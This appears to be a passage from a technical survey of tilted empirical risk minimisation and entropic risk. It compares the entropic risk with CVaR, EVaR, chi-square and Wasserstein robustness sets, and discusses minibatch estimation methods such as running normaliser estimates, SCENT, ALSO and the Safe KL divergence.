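The exponent t × loss must be dimensionless, so t has units of one over loss. If every loss is multiplied by c, the same t has the effect of an order c times larger on the original losses. This is easy to overlook with language models, where the loss may be summed or averaged over tokens. For responses of 500 tokens, the sum is 500 times the mean, so t = 1 on the mean corresponds to t = 0.002 on the sum. Readers can therefore tell little about the strength of the reweighting from t unless they also know the scale of the losses. At t = 200, the weights of two examples have a ratio of only 1.22 if their losses differ by 0.001, but about 500 million if their losses differ by 0.1.

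The most common way to choose t is to try several values and compare the trained models on validation data. Li and colleagues did this in their 2023 experiments that traded one objective against another, such as fairness against average performance. They tried 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 50, 100 and 200, and chose the value with the best fairness that did not worsen average performance. When no value was best on every measure, they reported several. The comparison needs a criterion other than R_t, because the lowest R_t that any model can reach never falls as t grows, and choosing the t with the lowest R_t would therefore favour the smallest value tried. A grid search also takes one training run per value, and the validation set needs enough rare examples to show whether performance on them improved.

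A second method fixes the KL radius ε and lets the losses determine t, as in the duality formula. *RAD-TFM* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, proves that the matching t is unique whenever the radius is too small for the adversary to put all the weight on the highest-loss examples. With equal starting weights, the radius also keeps the entropy of the adversary's weights at or above log N − ε. Exponentiating this entropy gives the effective number of examples that share the weight, which is therefore at least N × exp(−ε). This minimum is easier to interpret than t and does not change with the units of the loss.

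The order t that matches a given radius still depends on the losses. A radius of 0.387 corresponds to t = 1 for model A but to t of about 13.9 for model B. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) finds the same dependence in reinforcement learning. Its adversary perturbs the predicted next state within a fixed KL radius, and the matching order differs for each state-action pair, so a single t would allow larger perturbations for some pairs than for others.

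Recent language-model papers handle the changing order differently. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026), on training with human feedback, keeps the radius fixed and recomputes t at every step by minimising R_t + ε/t. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the radius into a value of t and holds it fixed while the model updates, which the paper describes as an approximation. Recomputing t preserves the meaning of the radius but requires a one-dimensional search at each step, which takes little compute compared with running the model. The search uses only the current batch's losses, so the resulting t is noisy.

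A third option is to raise t on a schedule, starting near ordinary training and moving towards the worst case. A fixed radius can have this effect without a schedule, because t has to rise as the losses become more equal. Evidence for hand-set schedules is thin. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (Qiu, Lumbreras and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which ascending schedules could outperform a fixed tilt, but the task was to tune a quantum circuit to reach a low energy, estimated from a limited number of measurements. Because the energy is minimised, the paper uses a negative tilt, which emphasises the best outcomes. A stronger tilt can make a nearly flat objective steeper, but the number of measurements needed for a reliable gradient grows exponentially with the tilt. In experiments on a graph-partitioning problem, modest fixed tilts could help and very large ones hurt.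 The trade-off between a steeper objective and a noisier estimate may well carry over to training with positive t, but these simulations do not test that.

All of these methods still require judgement, because someone has to choose the radius, and a schedule has more settings to choose than a single number. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025), which studies tilting on streaming data, lists automatic selection of t from the task or the data as an open problem. For now, a sensible starting point is to measure the spread of losses after ordinary training and try values of t for which t times that spread is around one. Much smaller values leave training almost unchanged, while much larger ones may concentrate it on a handful of examples.

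### Negative t

The formula for R_t also works when t is negative. An example's weight is still proportional to exp(t × loss), so it now falls as the loss rises. Of the four examples, the one with the highest loss has 25% of the weight at t = 0, 5% at t = −1 and under 1% at t = −2. For negative t, R_t is below the average loss, and it approaches the smallest loss as t goes to minus infinity.

Flipping the signs of both t and the losses turns the variational form from a maximum into a minimum:

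R_t = min over q of { E_q[loss] + (1/|t|) KL(q||p) }

When t is negative, the weights are chosen to lower the average loss instead of raising it, so they shift towards examples the model already fits, with the same penalty for shifting as when t is positive. Training with negative t therefore lets the model discount part of the data. This is reasonable when the high-loss examples are mostly recording errors or wrong labels, but dangerous when they are rare, genuine cases.

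Convexity is lost in the process, because a minimum of convex functions, unlike a maximum, need not be convex. With one parameter, the second derivative of R_t is

tilted average of the losses' second derivatives + t × tilted variance of their slopes

The second term adds to the curvature when t is positive and subtracts from it when t is negative. Li and colleagues generalize this to many parameters.

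If a model fits a single number to the observations 0, 0 and 4 with squared error as the loss, ordinary training gives the mean, 1.33. A very large positive t gives the midpoint, 2, which minimizes the largest error. At t = −1 the objective has two minima. One is almost exactly at 0 and fits only the two zeros, with R_t about 0.41. The other is almost exactly at 4 and fits only the outlier, with R_t about 1.10. The objective rises to 4 at the midpoint, so gradient descent that starts near 4 will stop there, although the minimum near 0 is lower.

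To avoid such minima, Li and colleagues start from the ordinary solution at t = 0 and lower t gradually, following the solution as it changes. The solution moved continuously in their experiments, but they do not prove that it always will. They found that results on noisy data depended little on the exact value of t, and then used t = −2 for all their work on such data. They also warn that the method can fit the outliers instead of the clean data when the outliers have a structure of their own, as outliers planted by an attacker would.

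The best sign for t therefore depends on why some losses are high, which can't be determined from the losses alone. In two small online experiments, *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* finds that negative t works better for fitting a line through contaminated data and positive t works better for detecting outliers. With negative t, the outlier classifier seldom flags anything. For datasets that contain both rare cases and wrong labels, Li and colleagues define a two-level objective with one order within groups and another across them. A practitioner could use a negative order within each class to give less weight to examples with suspect labels, and a positive order across classes to give more weight to those with the highest losses.

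## Comparison with conditional value at risk and other risk measures

Entropic risk is one of several ways to turn a set of losses into a single number above their average. Finance theorists compare these measures by which axioms they satisfy, meaning the properties that a sensible risk measure should have. Many of the measures also equal the worst average loss that an adversary could cause by choosing from some set of changes to the data, so they can be compared by the changes the adversary is allowed to make.

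### Four axioms

For losses, the usual axioms are:

- Monotonicity: if no loss falls, the risk does not fall.
- Translation: adding a constant c to every loss adds c to the risk.
- Convexity: the risk of a weighted average of two losses is at most the same weighted average of their risks.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a non-negative c multiplies the risk by c.

A convex risk measure satisfies the first three, and a coherent one satisfies all four.

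R_t is convex. For fixed weights q, the adversary's score is an average loss minus a constant. This score satisfies the first three axioms, and taking the maximum over q preserves them. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) instead derives convexity from Hölder's inequality.

R_t is not a coherent risk measure, because doubling every loss does not generally double R_t. For losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, R_1 is 1.02. Doubling the losses raises it to 2.69, which is more than twice 1.02 because it equals 2 × R_2 of the original losses.

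This can change which model has the lower risk. At t = 0.4, the model with these four losses has a lower entropic risk than the model with losses 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. If every loss doubles, the first model's risk is 1.88 and the second's is 1.60.

Föllmer and Knispel explain in *Convex Risk Measures* that the penalty in a coherent measure is either zero or infinite, which restricts the adversary to a fixed set of weightings. The measure is the worst-case average loss over that set. Limiting the KL divergence to a fixed radius therefore gives a coherent measure, while applying a fixed penalty per unit of KL divergence gives one that is convex but not coherent.

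Coherence is not always an advantage, because it requires positive homogeneity. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, call this property questionable in finance because it makes any multiple of an acceptable position acceptable. A bank that can absorb a loss of a million may not survive a loss of a billion. Positive homogeneity is convenient in machine learning when multiplying every loss by a constant only changes the units, as is often the case.

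### Adding up independent losses

If X and Y are independent, the average of exp(t(X + Y)) is the average of exp(tX) times the average of exp(tY). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

R_t(X + Y) = R_t(X) + R_t(Y)

If two losses are drawn independently from the four and added, the 16 equally likely totals have an R_1 of 2.04, exactly twice the R_1 of one draw. If the second draw always repeats the first, the average total is still 1.30, but R_1 rises to 2.69. R_1 is therefore not a coherent risk measure, because a coherent measure never gives a total more risk than the sum of the separate risks.

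Additivity nearly characterises the entropic risk. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, consider rules that depend only on the distribution of a bounded loss and give a sure loss of c the value c. They prove that any such rule that is monotone and adds over independent losses is a weighted average of R_t at different orders. The orders can be negative, and the mean, minimum and maximum count as limiting cases. (In an aside, Mu and colleagues call the entropic risk coherent. This is a slip, since they also note that it is not positively homogeneous.)

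The restriction to bounded losses matters because R_t can be infinite when losses have heavy tails. *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (2026) allows heavier tails and replaces monotonicity with the requirement that spreading losses out around the same mean never lowers the risk. If the variance is finite, the only additive rules that meet this requirement are the mean plus a non-negative multiple of the variance. These rules can give absurd rankings. With a multiple of 1, an even chance of losing 0 or 10 scores 5 + 25 = 30, while losing 10 for certain scores only 10.

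### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest threshold that at most a fraction α of losses exceed. For the four losses at α = 0.5, it is 0.2. Many authors quote the confidence level 1 − α instead, so a "95% VaR" has α = 0.05.

Föllmer and Weber describe VaR as the industry standard in finance but identify two serious defects, one of which is that it does not depend on the size of the losses beyond the threshold. Raising the worst of the four losses from 2 to 200 leaves VaR at 0.2.

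VaR is also not convex. Suppose X is 1 on 3% of examples and 0 elsewhere, and Y is 1 on a different 3% and 0 elsewhere. At α = 0.05, both have a VaR of zero. Their average is 0.5 on 6% of examples, so its VaR is 0.5. VaR is hard to minimise in training because it is usually neither smooth nor convex in the model's parameters.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of losses. For the four losses at α = 0.5, it is (0.3 + 2.0)/2 = 1.15. Li and colleagues give an equivalent formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev:

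CVaR = min over γ of { γ + (1/α) E[max(loss − γ, 0)] }

Setting γ to the VaR gives the minimum, which here is 0.2 + 2 × 0.475 = 1.15. CVaR is coherent, and the formula remains convex in the parameters when the individual losses are.

CVaR's adversary may multiply any example's weight by at most 1/α, without penalty. It maximizes the weighted loss by applying the full factor to the fraction α of examples with the highest losses and giving the rest zero weight. At α = 0.5, the four weights are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5.

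Föllmer and Knispel write the CVaR adversary and the entropic adversary in the same form. Each has a penalty E_p[g(q/p)], where q/p is the factor by which an example's weight changes. For CVaR, g is zero up to 1/α and infinite beyond it. For R_t, g(x) = (1/t) x log x, which has no such jump.

CVaR does not change when the losses of easy examples change slightly. If the loss of 0.1 rises to 0.2, CVaR stays at 1.15, while R_1 rises by about 0.01. *Entropic Risk-Averse Generalized Momentum Methods* (2022) counts this insensitivity as a disadvantage of CVaR.

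CVaR also gives equal weight to every example beyond its threshold. At α = 0.5 it weights the losses of 0.3 and 2.0 equally, whereas the tilted weights at t = 1 are 0.12 and 0.67.

The cap limits how much one example can matter. In the earlier case of a single loss of 20 among a million examples, the entropic risk at t = 1 puts 99.8% of the weight on that example. CVaR at α = 0.01 can give it at most 100 times its original weight, or 0.01% of the total. This limit helps if the example is mislabeled, but training with CVaR may do little about the example if it is a real catastrophe.

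### From Chernoff's bound to EVaR

Entropic value at risk (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid introduced, connects the entropic risk to these tail measures. It comes from Chernoff's bound on the probability of a large loss. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity reaches a positive threshold with probability at most its mean divided by that threshold. Applying this to exp(t × loss) gives, for every t above 0,

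P[loss ≥ a] ≤ E[exp(t × loss)] / exp(t × a)

Setting the right side equal to α and solving for a gives

a = R_t + (1/t) log(1/α)

At most a fraction α of losses can reach this a, so it is an upper bound on VaR. Every t gives a valid bound, and EVaR is the lowest of them:

EVaR = min over t above 0 of { R_t + (1/t) log(1/α) }

This formula gives the worst average loss within a KL radius ε = log(1/α). EVaR is therefore coherent, and its adversary may use any weights in that KL ball. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) gives the radius as −log(1 − α) because its α is the confidence level. In *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, Delbaen (2015) points out that Ahmadi-Javid's duality proof relies on an unstated property, the weak compactness of KL balls. This property holds automatically on a finite dataset.

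For the four losses at α = 0.5, the radius is 0.693 and the minimum is near t = 1.4, where EVaR is about 1.66. The worst-case weights are about 0.055, 0.063, 0.072 and 0.810. CVaR would limit the weight on the worst example to 0.5.

At every level, VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR. CVaR is at least VaR because it averages the losses at or beyond the VaR threshold. CVaR is also the largest expected loss over reweightings q of the data distribution p that increase no example's weight by more than a factor of 1/α. For any such q, log(q/p) is at most log(1/α), so its average under q, KL(q||p), is too. EVaR is at least CVaR because it is the largest expected loss over all q with KL(q||p) ≤ log(1/α), which include every q allowed for CVaR.

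For Gaussian losses at α = 0.05, VaR is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, CVaR 2.06 and EVaR 2.45. EVaR at 5% is about as strict as CVaR at just under 2%. With heavy tails the gap can be infinite, because CVaR is finite whenever the mean loss is finite, while EVaR is finite only if the average of exp(t × loss) is finite for some positive t.

Pooling independent insurance contracts reduces the capital needed for each contract under EVaR, but not under R_t. Föllmer and Knispel show that the EVaR requirement per contract falls towards the average loss as the pool grows. For n contracts whose losses have standard deviation σ, the margin above that average is about σ × √(2 log(1/α)/n).

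### Tilted value at risk

EVaR can be a loose upper bound on VaR. Föllmer and Knispel report that CVaR is the smallest convex risk measure that depends only on the loss distribution and is never below VaR. Any upper bound on VaR that is tighter than CVaR must therefore either depend on more than the loss distribution or fail to be a convex risk measure.

Li and colleagues propose such a bound, called tilted value at risk (TiVaR), which uses a known lower limit m on the losses. They set m to the smallest loss that any model can achieve on any example. For positive t, exp(t(loss − m)) − 1 is never negative, so Markov's inequality gives

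P[loss ≥ a] ≤ (E[exp(t(loss − m))] − 1) / (exp(t(a − m)) − 1)

When Chernoff's bound is below one, subtracting 1 from its numerator and denominator makes it smaller. Applying Markov's inequality to 1 − exp(t(loss − m)) gives the same formula for negative t. Setting the right side equal to α and solving for a gives

TiVaR = min over t of { m + (1/t) log[(E[exp(t(loss − m))] − (1 − α)) / α] }

The minimum is over all positive and negative values of t for which the quantity inside the logarithm is positive. Li and colleagues prove that TiVaR lies between VaR and EVaR, but it can be either smaller or larger than CVaR. The table uses the four losses with m = 0.

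| Level α | VaR | TiVaR | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 1.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

TiVaR is the tighter bound when α is large. At α = 0.75, its minimum is at a negative order, t ≈ −3.4, which gives less weight to high losses. As α approaches 1, VaR and TiVaR approach the smallest loss, but CVaR and EVaR cannot fall below the average. TiVaR therefore suits training where many high losses are noise and the aim is a typical or low loss. It is of little use when the concern is the worst 1% of cases.

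### Chi-square balls

KL divergence is only one way to measure how far the adversary has moved the weights. The chi-square divergence averages the squared relative change:

χ²(q, p) = E_p[(q/p − 1)²]

Let the adversary use any weights with χ² at most ρ, and write m for the mean loss and v for the variance. The increase in average loss is E_p[(q/p − 1)(loss − m)], and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds this by √(ρ × v). Hence

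worst average loss ≤ m + √(ρ × v)

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves a dual form of this relation. The weights that attain the bound increase linearly with the loss, and the bound is exact if they are all non-negative. For the four losses at ρ = 1, the weights are about 0.07, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.68, and the worst average is 0.65 + 0.78 = 1.43. At a larger radius, the formula would make some weights negative, so the adversary gives the easiest examples zero weight instead, and the worst average falls below the bound.

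A chi-square ball thus adds roughly a multiple of the standard deviation to the average loss, while R_t at small t adds a multiple of the variance. This difference comes from fixing the radius, not from the choice of divergence. A small KL ball also adds a multiple of the standard deviation, √(2ε × v), which follows from minimising m + (t/2)v + ε/t over t.

The worst-case average loss over a chi-square ball of radius 1/α − 1 also lies between CVaR and EVaR. The ball contains every reweighting that CVaR allows, because if no weight grows by more than a factor of 1/α, then χ² is at most 1/α − 1. Jensen's inequality gives KL(q||p) ≤ log(1 + χ²), so the ball lies inside the KL ball of radius log(1/α) that defines EVaR. At α = 0.5, the worst-case averages are 1.15 for CVaR, 1.43 for the chi-square ball and 1.66 for EVaR.

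### Moving examples to new inputs

Optimal transport measures the minimum total cost of turning one distribution into another, given a cost for moving probability between points. The Wasserstein distance bases this cost on the distance between the points. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) defines Wasserstein, KL and chi-square sets for training language models. Of these, only the Wasserstein set lets the adversary replace a training input with one that is not in the data.

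Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, give the dual formula. For a transport budget r,

worst average loss = inf over λ above 0 of { λr + E_p[sup over z′ of (loss(z′) − λ × cost(z, z′))] }

For each example z, the inner maximisation searches for an input z′ that has a higher loss after subtracting a penalty for moving there from z. If moving an input a distance d can change the loss by at most L × d, a Wasserstein budget of r on the average distance raises the average loss by at most L × r. The Wasserstein objective therefore penalises sensitivity to changes in the input, whereas the entropic risk penalises differences in loss between examples. If a model has the same loss on every training example, reweighting the examples cannot raise its average loss, but small changes to the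 inputs still may.

The cost function determines which changes count. One common choice assigns zero cost to moving an input within a fixed distance and forbids moving it farther or changing its label. This corresponds to standard adversarial training, in which a simulated attacker perturbs each input.

Birrell and Shen also study sets that let an adversary both move and reweight examples. With KL divergence, the worst average loss is the minimum over t of R_t + r/t, where R_t is computed from the net losses given by the inner maximisation with λ = 1/t. The adversary finds a bad input near each example, then gives more weight to those with the highest net losses.

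Transport budgets can also exaggerate rare events. *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows this for power-system planning. In its example, electricity demand is 1, 1.5, 2 or 4, and the extreme value of 4 has a probability of 1%. A Wasserstein budget of 0.15 lets the adversary raise that probability to 8.5%, and the best amount of extra generating capacity rises from 0.5 to 1.5. With a measure that is 97% KL divergence and 3% Wasserstein distance, the probability of the extreme event rises to only 4.79%.

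The comparison is less favourable to KL divergence than it looks, because the published worst-case probabilities for the combined measure use a budget of only about 0.04. With a budget of 0.15 in that measure, the adversary could raise the probability of the extreme event to at least 10%. How much either set exaggerates the probability of a rare event depends on how the planner matches the two budgets.

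### What each choice assumes about deployment

Each adversary corresponds to an assumption about how deployment data will differ from the training data. CVaR's adversary can choose any distribution q that satisfies q ≤ p/α, where p is the training distribution. This condition holds exactly when p is a mixture in which q has a share of α. CVaR at α = 0.1 therefore bounds the average loss in deployment on any subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of the training data, even if nobody has identified it.

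KL balls allow much larger increases in the weight of rare cases. Suppose one type of input makes up 0.1% of the training data and 10% of the deployment data, with everything else in its original proportions. CVaR covers this shift only if α is 0.01 or less. A chi-square ball needs a radius of about 9.8, which corresponds to α = 0.09. A KL ball needs a radius of only 0.37, so EVaR covers the shift even at α = 0.69. CVaR and EVaR therefore give different protection at the same α.

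| Objective | Adversary's limit | Kind of deployment shift it suits |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | Each weight grows by at most 1/α | Use on one unknown subpopulation of at least a known size |
| Chi-square ball | Average squared change in weights | Moderate changes in the mix of known cases |
| EVaR | KL radius log(1/α) | Changes in the mix, with large increases for a few rare cases |
| R_t | No fixed limit, but a price of 1/t | Changes in the mix whose size is hard to specify but whose plausibility falls with KL divergence |
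| Wasserstein ball | Average cost of moving | New inputs close to known ones |

Wasserstein sets need a distance that reflects how the data will change after training. If the distance compares pixels, a night-time photograph of a road is far from a daytime one, so a set with a small radius will not cover the change from day to night. If the correct label for an input changes, reweighting can help only if the training data already contain that input with the new label. A Wasserstein set can cover such a change only if its transport cost function allows labels to change.

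## Minimising the entropic risk with minibatches

The exact gradient of R_t is the sum of the examples' gradients, each weighted by exp(t × loss)/(N × Z), where the normaliser Z is the average of exp(t × loss) over all N examples. Computing Z takes a pass over the whole dataset, and the result is out of date as soon as the model changes. Neural networks train on minibatches of tens to thousands of examples, so a practical method has to estimate Z or avoid computing it.

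### Why a minibatch gives a biased gradient

The simplest method treats each minibatch as if it were the whole dataset and computes tilted weights within it. *Multilevel Stochastic Gradient Descent for Risk-Averse PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2026), which studies differential equations with random inputs, writes the exact gradient as the average of exp(t × loss) × ∇loss divided by the average of exp(t × loss). A minibatch gives an unbiased estimate of each average, but the ratio of two unbiased estimates is usually biased. When a batch contains a high-loss example, both estimates rise, and dividing by the larger denominator removes much of that example's influence.

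The value of R_t has a similar bias, because the average of several logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. The table shows R_1 and the tilted weights at t = 1, computed within each batch and averaged over every possible batch of each size from the losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0.

| Batch size | Average of the batches' R_1 | Average weight on the worst example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
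| 2 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 4 (all the data) | 1.02 | 0.67 |

Gradient descent with weights computed within each batch minimises the average of the batches' entropic risks rather than R_t, the entropic risk of the full dataset. With a batch size of 1, the only example has a weight of 1 whatever its loss, so the method is ordinary training at every t. With larger batches, the objective lies between the average loss and R_t.

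Increasing t cannot make up for a small batch. An example's weight within a batch of size B is at most 1, and the example appears in a fraction B/N of batches, so its average weight is at most B times its weight in ordinary training. In the earlier case of one loss of 20 among a million losses of zero, the exact tilted weight on the high-loss example is 99.8% at t = 1. With batches of 1,000, its average weight is about 0.1%, which is the maximum for any t.

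### Larger batches and effective sample size

For large batches, expanding the logarithm to second order gives the size of the bias in R_t:

bias ≈ (κ − 1)/(2tB), where κ = E[exp(2t × loss)] / E[exp(t × loss)]²

The ratio κ is 1 when all losses are equal and grows as the exponentials of a few examples become much larger than the rest. For the four losses at t = 1, κ is 1.93.

Dividing N by κ gives the effective sample size, which also equals one over the sum of the squared tilted weights. Here it is 4/1.93, or about 2.1. Averaging with these weights is roughly as noisy as taking a plain average of 2.1 examples. (The entropy-based count from the discussion of KL radii gives 2.7, because it penalises one dominant weight less.)

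If losses are Gaussian, κ = exp(t² × variance). The effective share of the data is then 37% when t times the standard deviation is 1, 1.8% when it is 2, and 0.01% when it is 3. A batch of 1,000 has an effective size of about 370 examples when the product is 1 and 18 when it is 2. When it is 3, half of Z comes from about 0.13% of the examples, and a batch of 1,000 contains only one or two of these on average.

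Levy and colleagues analysed the large-batch method in 2020. *A Geometry-Aware Efficient Algorithm for Compositional Entropic Risk Minimization* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result for convex losses, which is that reaching an error of ε takes batches of order 1/ε and about 1/ε³ examples in total. The batch size follows from the bias formula, and the method takes on the order of 1/ε² steps, as in ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a thousand times as many examples, compared with a hundred times for the average loss.

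The batch can also grow during training, since early steps don't need an accurate gradient. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* (2026) uses k samples at step k in a portfolio problem with entropic risk as the objective. Its 500 steps use 125,250 samples, about half the 250,000 that a constant batch of 500 would use.

### A running estimate of the normaliser

Since the logarithm does not change which model is best, one could drop it and minimise the average of exp(t × loss). The minibatch gradient is then unbiased and no longer involves Z. But step sizes vary widely, because each example's gradient contains the factor exp(t × loss). At t = 5, this factor is about 22,000 for a loss of 2.0 and 1.6 for a loss of 0.1, so with a learning rate small enough for the first example, the second barely changes the model.

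Dividing every gradient by the same constant would fix the scale without introducing bias. Within-batch weighting is biased because its divisor changes with the examples in the batch. Li and colleagues therefore keep a running estimate of R_t, called R̂ here, which changes slowly. They initialise it from a pass over the data, then repeat these steps:

1. Draw a minibatch and compute its own entropic risk, R_B.
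2. Replace R̂ with (1/t) log[(1 − a) exp(t × R̂) + a exp(t × R_B)], where a is a mixing rate between 0 and 1.
3. Give each example in the batch the weight exp(t × (loss − R̂)).
4. Average the weighted gradients and update the model.

Step 2 averages exponentials rather than values of R_B. If the model were fixed, exp(t × R̂) would be an unbiased estimate of Z, whereas a running average of R_B would still have the batchwise bias, no matter how many batches it covered.

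Some bias remains because the method updates R̂ with a batch and then uses R̂ to weight the same batch. Suppose R̂ is exactly right for the four losses at t = 1, the mixing rate is 0.1, and the method draws one example. Averaged over the four possible draws, the worst example's weight is 0.57 instead of 0.67. Using an independent draw to update R̂ brings the average back to 0.67. A mixing rate close to zero does too, but R̂ then lags behind as the model changes. Li and colleagues use independent batches in their convergence proofs and a single batch in their experiments, after finding that the two performed similarly.

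With a single batch, step 2 also limits the weights. R̂ already includes each example in the batch, so no weight can exceed B/a, and no example can contribute more than 1/a times its own gradient to the step. On average, an example can have up to B/a times its ordinary share of the weight, compared with B times for within-batch weighting. For the single loss of 20 among a million examples, batches of 1,000 and a mixing rate of 0.01 raise the maximum average weight from 0.1% to 10%. Most of that weight is applied in about one step in every thousand, with a gradient up to 100 times its normal size.

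#### Compositional methods

Optimisation theorists call this kind of problem compositional because the objective applies one function, the logarithm, to the average of another, the exponential. The standard approach keeps a running average of the inner function and uses it to evaluate the slope of the outer one. Step 2 computes this running average, which equals exp(t × R̂).

Qi and colleagues (2021) and Li and colleagues were among the first to apply compositional methods to the log of an average of exponentials, according to Wei and colleagues. These methods work with batches of constant size, but for convex losses the first guarantees for the basic method required order 1/ε⁴ examples, which is worse than using large batches. Later versions reached 1/ε² with nested loops and extra smoothness assumptions. Wei and colleagues show that the basic method itself needs only order 1/ε², so the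 higher early figure was largely due to the earlier proofs.

Their own algorithm, SCENT, starts from another formula for the entropic risk:

R_t = min over c of { c + (1/t) × (E[exp(t × (loss − c))] − 1) }

The derivative with respect to c is 1 − E[exp(t × (loss − c))], which is zero when c = R_t. The logarithm outside the average is gone, so a minibatch gives unbiased gradients for both the model and c. Wei and colleagues trace the formula to Ben-Tal and Teboulle's 1986 work in mathematical economics.

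However, ordinary gradient steps on c can overshoot badly. If t = 5 and c = 0, drawing the example with a loss of 2.0 gives a slope in c of about −22,000, so a learning rate of 0.01 moves c to about 220. Every example's weight is then practically zero, and c falls by only 0.01 per step. The model learns almost nothing during the roughly 22,000 steps c takes to recover.

SCENT replaces this step with one adapted to the exponential's shape. Wei and colleagues derive a closed-form update for the running estimate of the normaliser:

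new Z = (1 − a) × old Z + a × exp(t × loss), with a = s × old Z / (1 + s × old Z)

Here s is a step size. This is again a running average, but the mixing rate a depends on Z. Early in training, when losses and Z are high, the estimate adapts quickly, and it averages over more draws as Z falls. An infinite s gives a = 1, which is the within-batch method, including its full bias. Because each new value is an average, log Z stays within the range of t × loss. Wei and colleagues prove this in the preprint and contrast it with ordinary gradient steps.

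Wei and colleagues report that SCENT consistently beat existing methods in experiments on DRO, image-text training and classification with hundreds of thousands of classes. The classification problem is harder than training on R_t in one respect, because it has a separate normaliser for every training example, while R_t has only one.

### Storing the adversary's weights

Another way to avoid estimating Z is to store the adversary's weights q and update them alongside the model. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin et al., 2025) presents ALSO, an algorithm that does this. The weights can belong to single examples or to groups, such as classes. ALSO updates the model with Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. The updates to the model and to q both extrapolate from the previous gradient to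 avoid overshooting.

Leaving out the extrapolation, the weight update is

new q ∝ q^(1 − s/t) × p^(s/t) × exp(s × loss)

where p is the starting weight and s is a step size. The exponential moves weight towards high losses, and the power of p pulls it back. If the losses stay fixed, the weights converge to the tilted weights of order t. For the four losses with t = 1 and s = 0.5, the worst example's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.45, then to 0.56, and approaches 0.67.

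Feoktistov and colleagues consider this delay an advantage. Early in training, a high loss may mean only that the model has not learned the example yet, and the exact tilted weight on that example would increase immediately. The objective is also linear in the losses for fixed q, so minibatch gradients are unbiased given the current weights. Feoktistov and colleagues prove convergence for smooth non-convex losses.

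Stored weights work better for a handful of groups than for a million separate examples. The method multiplies an example's loss by N/B whenever the example appears, to make up for the steps in which it is absent. If s is small enough that one appearance changes the weight by a moderate factor, the weights need roughly t × loss passes over the data to adjust, or about 20 passes for a loss of 20 at t = 1.

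In Feoktistov and colleagues' objective for groups, each group's term is proportional to its total loss, not its average. Suppose a rare class makes up 1% of the data and has an average loss of 5, while the other class has an average loss of 0.1. The rare class contributes 0.05 to the overall average loss and the common class contributes 0.099, so an adversary starting from equal weights favours the common class. Feoktistov and colleagues also allow unequal starting weights and sampling by group first, and the problem is corrected if both classes are drawn equally often.

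### Safe KL divergence

Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, change the objective slightly so that minibatches give unbiased gradients and no weight can become extreme. They replace the adversary's KL penalty with what they call the Safe KL divergence. Writing x = q/p for the factor by which an example's weight changes, it is the average under p of

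x log x + 1 + ((1 − ρx)/ρ) × log(1 − ρx) for x up to 1/ρ

and it is infinite if any x exceeds 1/ρ. The parameter ρ lies between 0 and 1. As ρ shrinks to zero, the divergence approaches KL(q||p).

Maximising over q turns this penalty into the following objective:

min over c of { c − 1/t + (1/(tρ)) × E[log(1 + ρ exp(t × (loss − c)))] }

The function log(1 + exp(u)), called softplus, behaves like exp(u) when u is very negative and like u when u is large. The objective therefore resembles the formula behind SCENT, except that its growth changes from exponential to linear once a loss is far above c. The objective remains convex when the individual losses are convex.

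Write u = t × (loss − c). Each example's gradient has the weight

exp(u) / (1 + ρ exp(u))

which is always below 1/ρ. The gradient for c is 1 minus the average weight, so at the best c the weights average to 1. Both gradients are plain averages over examples, so a minibatch of any size estimates them without bias. They are unbiased for the softplus objective, however, and not for R_t. The approximation error depends on ρ and does not shrink with larger batches.

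For the four losses at t = 1, the worst example has 67% of the weight under the exact entropic risk, 66% with ρ = 0.01, 62% with ρ = 0.1, and 40% with ρ = 0.5, which caps any example at twice its ordinary share. The single loss of 20 among a million examples needs a much smaller ρ, because with ρ = 0.001 its share cannot exceed 0.1%, the same limit as within-batch weighting with batches of 1,000.

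CVaR at level ρ imposes the same cap. Gladin and colleagues show that their objective approaches the entropic risk as ρ goes to zero and, up to a constant, CVaR as t goes to infinity. A practitioner who wants extra weight on high losses but does not trust any single example may prefer a moderate cap to the exact entropic risk.

#### The convergence bound

For convex losses, Gladin and colleagues prove that after K stochastic gradient steps the expected error in t × R_t is at most

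D × √(M² + 1) / (ρ√K) + 2ρκ

D measures the initial distance from the solution, including the possible range of c. M bounds the typical size of the gradient of t × loss. κ is the largest value of the earlier ratio over all allowed models, and ρ must be below 1/(2κ). The first term is the optimisation error, and the second is the error from replacing KL divergence. A smaller ρ reduces the second term but increases the first.

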